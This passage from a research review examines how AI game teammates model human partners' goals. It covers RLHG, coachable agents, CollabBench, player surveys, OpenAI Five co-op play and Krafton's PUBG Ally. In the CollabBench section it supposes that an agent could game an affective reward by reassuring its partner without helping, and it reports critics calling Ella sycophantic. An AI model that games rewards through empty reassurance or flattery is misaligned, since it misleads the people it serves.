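|---|---|---|---|
| All with Ana | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half with each | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
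| 40% with Ana, 60% with Ben | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Although the sum weights Ana and Ben equally, the agent spends all its time with Ana and Ben gets nothing. This happens because Ana gains slightly more from each minute. The contested monster involved the same conflict, but between a person and the agent. An agent that maximised the smaller of the two gains would choose the last row.

The choice between these rules is a question of fairness, which more data on what Ana and Ben want can't settle. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to whom an assistant should prioritise. They also point out that an assistant would need to know what each bystander can do if it were to include many of them. This is less of a problem in a five-player team, since every player has a known hero with known abilities.

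All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the bystanders plan a path and never change how they respond. A human teammate who kept getting blocked could complain, take another route or leave.

### Goals the player states

People can also tell an agent what they want. The Honor of Kings researchers tried this before they developed RLHG. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the "meta-command", a message designed for both people and agents to interpret. A selector estimates the value of the available commands and picks a valuable one for each agent to follow. According to the paper, the resulting agents collaborated reasonably well with people and could work with different numbers of teammates at different skill levels.

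An agent that takes commands can serve several people without first inferring what each of them wants, but it still needs a way to choose between their requests. The selector does this by value. If that value measured only the chance of winning, the agent would give no weight to a player's personal goal, even after the player had stated it. It would turn down "leave this monster to me" whenever the request made a win slightly less likely.

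Sony's researchers let the player change the reward itself. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, train agents to perform one task in many styles, with the reward

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

The terms r₁, r₂ and so on each measure one style, and each θ sets how strongly the agent should follow it. The agent's network takes the θ values as input along with the state of the game. The program keeps changing the θ values during training, so that afterwards a user can change the agent's behaviour by choosing new values, without retraining it.

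This has the same form as the combined objective G + αGᴴ. RLHG's designers chose α = 2 for everyone, while the user of a coachable agent sets the weights and so decides how much performance to give up. For example, in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, an agent that saves its tyres drives more slowly. In the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, an agent that fights a strong enemy with a weak weapon wins less often.

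For Horizon Forbidden West, the researchers used 18 style measures, including preferences for particular weapons, and had the agent fight 19 types of enemy. They usually activated a single style per training episode, at a random strength. The program also reused every recorded step with four other style settings. For example, firing a certain weapon earns a different reward depending on whether the user asked the agent to use or avoid it, so one fight can train the agent on several requests.

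An agent trained on a numerical goal pursues the number and not the idea behind it, so a style measure can produce behaviour that its name doesn't suggest. In Gran Turismo, the tyre-saving style penalises wear. When the researchers gave it a negative weight, which rewards wear, the agent pleasantly surprised them by learning to drift, sliding the car sideways through corners. The game's aggressiveness setting works through a penalty zone around opposing cars, so a user who finds late braking or constant blocking aggressive might turn the setting down and see little change in either.

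These styles describe how the agent plays, while the goals in Honor of Kings concern what a human teammate achieves. The formula would allow both, so a designer could turn RLHG's four personal goals into four styles, and a player who cares about highlights but not resources could set the weights to match. But combining the styles might be difficult. In Horizon Forbidden West, training went badly when the researchers sampled all the styles independently, because many of them were incompatible. Most of their agents have only one or two styles active at a time.

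A player who states a goal through a setting can change it mid-game if they change their mind. But they have to know what they want and express it in terms the agent was trained on. Someone may ask for an aggressive teammate, lose three fights in a row and discover that they wanted a cautious one. An agent that also inferred goals from behaviour could use what the player does later as evidence that the setting no longer fits.

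### A reward for a simulated player's feelings

All these methods represent what a person is trying to do or could do. *CollabBench* (2026) also tries to represent how the person feels about the agent. It trains agents built on large language models in two settings, a household where partners look for objects and a version of *Overcooked*. The agents can talk to their partners as well as act.

The partner used in training is a simulated player. The researchers build it starting from the Big Five, a standard description of personality that covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait can be low, medium or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Several language models play the games with these personalities. The researchers group similar stretches of play and have a language model summarise each group as a profile that links personality to behaviour.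 Another model scores each profile on whether a player following it reasons in line with its personality and acts in line with that reasoning. Human experts then check the profiles with the best scores.

These partners are harder to work with than the standard ones. With untrained agents, household tasks took 9.3% more steps and scores in the cooking game fell by 23.1%. The agent in training then receives a reward of the form

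R = Rₑ + Rₐ

*CollabBench* trains game agents on two rewards. Rₑ measures how well the agent and a simulated player completed the whole task. Rₐ, an affective reward, scores at every step how well the agent's behaviour suits that player's profile. According to the paper, training on both raised game scores by 19.5% on average and ratings of helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy by 24.4%.

A player's overall impression of a match comes only at the end, when it is hard to tell which of the agent's actions caused it. The step-by-step reward solves this problem. But if the affective reward responds mainly to words, an agent could raise it by reassuring its partner at every step while doing no more of what the partner needs. In one example, the simulated player is anxious and indecisive, and the agent replies that it completely understands the anxiety before suggesting where to search, a message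 that takes almost no effort to produce. RLHG's reward is cruder, but the agent can earn it only if something happens in the game.

A simulated player can be run through thousands of games at little cost to show whether an agent adapts to different kinds of behaviour, but it can't establish that a person would enjoy playing with the agent. Its reactions come from a language model's simulation of how an anxious or agreeable person behaves, so a higher affective score means that the agent suits that simulation better. The consistency check may widen the gap between simulated and real players, because it favours players who always act in character, which real people often don't.

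Researchers could test the link by asking people to fill in a personality questionnaire, play with several agents and rate them. They could then check whether simulated players with matching personalities rank the agents in the same order. There is reason to expect some disagreement. In Carroll and colleagues' cooking game, the agent trained with a human model had a smaller advantage with people than with a simulated partner. That partner only had to imitate how people make soup, which is probably easier than imitating which agents they prefer.

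## Players' stated wishes, and AI teammates in public play

Several researchers have asked players directly what they want from a teammate, and a few companies have let the public play alongside their agents.

### What players ask for

In the goal survey behind RLHG, 30 players could each cast up to five votes, and a high MVP score received more votes than victory. Gao and colleagues listed eight goals, and the three outside the top five were kills, few deaths and more visible information.

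With so many votes per person, a goal can collect a lot of support without being anyone's favourite. If every player had picked five of the eight goals at random, each goal would have received about 19 votes on average, and the highest total would typically have been 22 or 23. A player who cares ten times as much about winning as about their MVP score still gives each goal one vote. The totals for these two goals differ only because some players voted for one and not the other. For the difference to be statistically significant, at least six players would need to have chosen the MVP score but not victory, even if nobody chose victory but not the MVP score.

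Some players may have left out victory because they took it for granted as the point of the game. The listed goals also overlap. Kills and deaths count towards the MVP part of the human reward, so someone who wanted kills could have voted for kills, for the MVP score or for both.

To measure how strongly players want something, researchers have to make them choose. They could offer a player two teammates, one who brings 50 wins and 40 highlights in 100 matches and another who brings 45 wins and 80 highlights. A player who finds them equally attractive values a win at eight highlights. RLHG traded wins for highlights at roughly that rate in the Honor of Kings trial, so anyone who values a win more highly would be worse off with it on these two measures. With enough such choices, a designer could set the weight α based on players' priorities.

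All eight goals are things the game can count. Participants could add others, but people filling in a form tend to pick from the options given, and the top five all came from the list. Nobody had to consider whether they wanted a say in the team's plan or a chance to practise an unfamiliar hero. Participants were also asked what they wanted to achieve, not what they wanted a teammate to do about it, and someone who enjoys collecting resources may not enjoy having four agents stand aside for them.

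In *An Ideal Human*, Zhang, McNeese and colleagues (2021) surveyed 213 people about AI teammates in multiplayer online games and then interviewed 20. Participants had mixed feelings about AI teammates but were generally positive about working with them in the future.

It is easy to approve of a future AI teammate, and players can each imagine a different one, such as a partner who follows orders or one who wins the match for them. The overall positive attitude in *An Ideal Human* is therefore a reason to keep developing AI teammates, but it doesn't show how much they should do.

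### Sarah and Sally

Černý's *Sarah and Sally* (2015) doesn't support the claim that people enjoy a game more when the AI behaves like a sidekick, though Gao and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim.

In Černý's puzzle game, two girls each have to reach their own door. Sarah, the player's character, is small enough to fit through narrow gaps. Sally is taller and can lift Sarah. Either can pull levers that rotate the whole level. The computer usually controls Sally, and only one character moves at a time. Neither partner can finish the puzzle alone.

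Sally doesn't learn. A search program looks for the sequence of moves for both characters with the lowest total penalty, assuming that the player will also play perfectly. Černý had to decide what to penalise, and his choices determined how much Sally left for the player to do. At first he heavily penalised switching between the characters because he expected players to find it annoying. Sally then performed long chains of actions, such as walking a long way to fetch a key that was close to Sarah.

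He removed that penalty and instead penalised turns in which a character did nothing. If the penalty for the player's inactivity was too low, Sally could do so much that the player felt redundant, but she could seem lazy if there was no penalty for her own inactivity. An agent with no reward for personal success can therefore still leave its partner little to do, because the shortest solution gives the agent most of the work.

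Players tried the game online. After five levels with the computer controlling Sally, they could play three more, and in one of these, chosen at random, they controlled both characters themselves. Twenty-eight people filled in at least one questionnaire about these later levels, and seventeen of them were game developers or AI researchers.

| Statement | Agreed after playing with the AI | Agreed after controlling both characters |
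|---|---|---|
| I had fun | 35 of 42 answers | 19 of 20 answers |
| The level was difficult | 13 of 42 answers | 11 of 20 answers |

Players agreed that Sally was helpful in 38 of 41 answers and that she was likeable in 32 of 39. Their ratings for fun, on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged 3.14 with the AI and 3.20 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When asked directly, 11 of 20 players said they did not prefer to control both characters.

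Černý suggests that Sally was too good at the puzzles and reduced the players' sense of achievement. Some comments fit this explanation. One player would rather have worked out a mistake alone than have the game point it out immediately. Another found it annoying to wait and see what Sally needed them to do. But the level without the AI was also a change from the previous ones, so its novelty may have made it more fun.

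The sample is probably biased in Sally's favour. After Černý fixed a fault in the recording, 41 more people started the game, but only 25 reached the first level with a questionnaire. Some of the other 16 may have left because they disliked playing with her.

The study did not compare Sally with a more selfish agent, so it can't show whether assistance makes a game more enjoyable than self-centred play. However, it found that players can consider an agent helpful and likeable without having more fun.

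Černý also describes Elizabeth, a companion in the commercial game *BioShock Infinite*. Her designers kept her out of the fighting and had her throw ammunition and medical supplies to the player. They wrote her a lot of dialogue and scripted her behaviour for many situations. Players received her very well, although her actions had little effect on the fights. A designer can evidently keep a companion from dominating by giving it a job the player doesn't want, but this doesn't work when the agent has to replace a human player with the same role as everyone else.

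### OpenAI Five as a teammate

In April 2019, at the event where OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI also staged a match between two teams of people and agents. Sheever and Blitz, two personalities from the Dota 2 scene, played against two others, Capitalist and ODPixel. Each pair had three agents as teammates, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

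The agents had practised only with copies of themselves. OpenAI (2019) says it trained them only to beat other bots and was surprised that they could play with people at all. It had considered a match with mixed teams at an earlier tournament but assumed the agents would need special training.

Sheever enjoyed playing with the agents. After one agent's hero sacrificed itself to save hers, she said that "he believed in me", something she didn't often get from human teammates. OpenAI reports that other testers felt supported, learned from the agents and generally had fun.

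An agent trained to win can make this sacrifice without valuing anything Sheever wanted for herself. With team spirit at its maximum, dying to save her hero was good play whenever her hero's survival was more useful to the team than the agent's own. Sheever joked that the agent had assumed she knew what she was doing, when she didn't. She may have been close to the truth, because self-play trains an agent to act as if its partner is highly skilled. That misplaced assumption felt like trust in this game, but the same kind of assumption left soups unserved in the kitchen experiments.

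Favourable remarks from a staged match are still weak evidence. OpenAI chose the occasion and decided which remarks to publish. The players were entertaining an audience, and playing alongside a famous agent for the first time is exciting whether or not it's a good teammate. Both sides had the same agents, so the result couldn't show whether a person does better with them than with human partners. The players also didn't have to use the agents as regular teammates over several weeks.

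Many people were willing to try an AI teammate during OpenAI Five's four days of open play, when the public could play with the agents as well as against them. Player.One (2019) reproduces OpenAI's totals, which include 35,466 cooperative games and 7,257 competitive ones. WIN.gg reports 18,689 participants in the cooperative mode and 15,019 in the competitive one.

Players had a good reason to prefer the cooperative mode, because playing against OpenAI Five meant almost certain defeat. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports how often people beat the agents and how long they played, but gives no ratings from the agents' human teammates. The number of cooperative games doesn't show how many players liked their first one enough to play another. OpenAI could have collected tens of thousands of ratings of agents trained to win by asking every player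 one question after each match.

### PUBG Ally

Seven years later, the game company Krafton tested an AI teammate that players could talk to in *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a battle royale shooting game in which dozens of players land on one map, search for weapons and try to be the last alive. In the new Ally Duo mode, a player teamed up with the AI character, called Ella. The public test ran for two weeks from 17 June 2026, according to GamesBeat.

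Two Krafton employees explained the system, called PUBG Ally, in an interview with NVIDIA, which supplied much of the technology. One program turns the player's speech into text. A small language model with 2 billion parameters interprets the text, checks the state of the match and decides what Ella should say and do. A language model is too slow to control aiming, moving and reacting to an attack, so a separate set of hand-built rules controls them.

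Ally learns a player's wishes mainly by being told. It also keeps a profile of each player between matches, including preferred weapons and favourite landing spots. In one early test, a player asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match on, it found one without being asked. This saves players from repeating themselves, but a remembered wish can go out of date, since someone who wanted a Beryl yesterday may want to try a different weapon today.

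To learn what players valued in a teammate, Krafton rented whole internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of its AI teammate, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. The developers had their own measure of a good teammate, a weighted sum of scores for things like dialogue and actions, but its rankings of the versions were very different from the testers'. Krafton therefore kept releasing several versions at a time and adjusted the weights to match players' preferences.

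Suppose version A scores 8 for its actions and 4 for its dialogue, and version B scores 6 and 7. If the designers give actions a weight of 0.7 and dialogue 0.3, A wins 6.8 to 6.3. If testers prefer B, equal weights would fit their judgement better, because B would then win 6.5 to 6.0.

The weights in RLHG's human reward could be adjusted in the same way. Players voted on the goals, but the designers chose the weights, and Krafton's experience suggests that such guesses can be badly wrong. However, reweighting can't add a quality that nobody measured. If testers rank only a few versions, many different sets of weights will fit their rankings, so the developers need new versions to check that the chosen weights still predict what testers like.

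### Missed enemies

Despite this preparation, the reviewer at PCGamesN called the mode a "creepy letdown". Ella marked an enemy more than 200 metres away. When the reviewer asked her to attack, she replied that there were no enemies in sight, although the reviewer could see two and had to kill both. Later she announced a care package, a crate of valuable equipment, and then wrongly said it had gone. As the reviewer approached it, an enemy shot them in full view of Ella, who told them they were down.

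Krafton's head of AI had told Inven Global that the hardest part of the project was getting Ally to talk and act at the same time without the two conflicting. The developers tried to keep Ella's statements accurate by having the language model look up the current state of the match instead of relying on its earlier output, but the reviewer reported that her statements still contradicted the game.

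TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) also criticised Ella as "borderline sycophantic". The writer was judging a demonstration video and other people's comments, so the article is better evidence of first impressions than of what Ella was like to play with. The writer also objected that the chatter can drown out the sounds that reveal where an enemy is. A companion that keeps talking to seem friendly may therefore make the player worse at the game. The writer thought Ella might still suit casual players who have no friends online and want to avoid abusive strangers.

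Ella failed because she lacked skill. She knew what the reviewer wanted, because the reviewer told her, and she didn't take the enemies or the crate away from the reviewer, as a dominant agent might have done. A teammate that understood 19 requests out of 20 but could carry out only half of those it understood would help 47.5% of the time, and perfect understanding would raise that only to 50%.

A teammate therefore needs to play well as well as model a person's goals. RLHG starts from an agent that already plays well. If Krafton gave Ella the same ability, Ella could dominate the game by finding every weapon and shooting every enemy first, which would leave its partner little to do.

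One bad session doesn't show how often Ella fails. The comments that Krafton's staff passed on to NVIDIA are mostly enthusiastic, but the company had a strong incentive to pick positive ones. Participants in the public test weren't typical players either. They needed a recent enough graphics card, as tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live, But You Need an RTX GPU* explains, and couldn't talk to other players in the mode. Ratings from all participants, and the share who returned for a second match, would be much more informative than the reviews or the company's selection.

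### Opponents that players can beat

*PUBG: Battlegrounds* had already used computer-controlled players as opponents. It began adding them to some matches in 2020 because newcomers kept losing to experienced players. The designers made them slightly worse than the average human player. Players knew that a match contained some AI opponents but couldn't tell which they were.

The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026) summarises a forthcoming *Information Systems Research* study of the change. After the AI opponents arrived, people spent about 50% more time in the game, and team play rose by about 28%. The researchers believe that easier victories gave players confidence, which made them more willing to join their friends and take responsibility for a team.

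The summary compares play before and after the change but describes no comparison group, so the 50% figure may include a large increase that would have happened anyway. In 2020, pandemic lockdowns gave many people more time for games and fewer other ways to see their friends. The researchers could separate the effect of the lockdowns from that of the new opponents by following similar players who didn't meet those opponents over the same months.

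The summary also leaves unclear what rose by 28%. If total team play rose by that much, its share of all play fell by about 15%. If the share rose by that much, total team play rose by 92%. The second reading gives much stronger support to the claim that AI opponents made people more sociable.

The effect on players' confidence, if it's real, came from opponents that were easy enough to beat. A teammate that makes winning easier could have the same effect, or could take away the sense of achievement, as Černý suspected Sally had done. Hiding the AI also works differently for teammates, because a player who shoots an unlabelled opponent can believe they have beaten a person, but a player who spends a whole match beside an agent will see how much of the work it did.

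The PUBG opponents are still a useful precedent, because their designers gave up playing strength to make the game better for people. Gao and colleagues, who write that their AI is already in use in games, also have newcomers in mind. They suggest adding agents that help their partners to a teaching mode, where people and agents team up against the computer, as a cheap way to hold beginners' interest, but they give no figures on whether it does. Their trial included no beginners, who might want something other than a high MVP score, such as a teammate who makes the game easier to learn.
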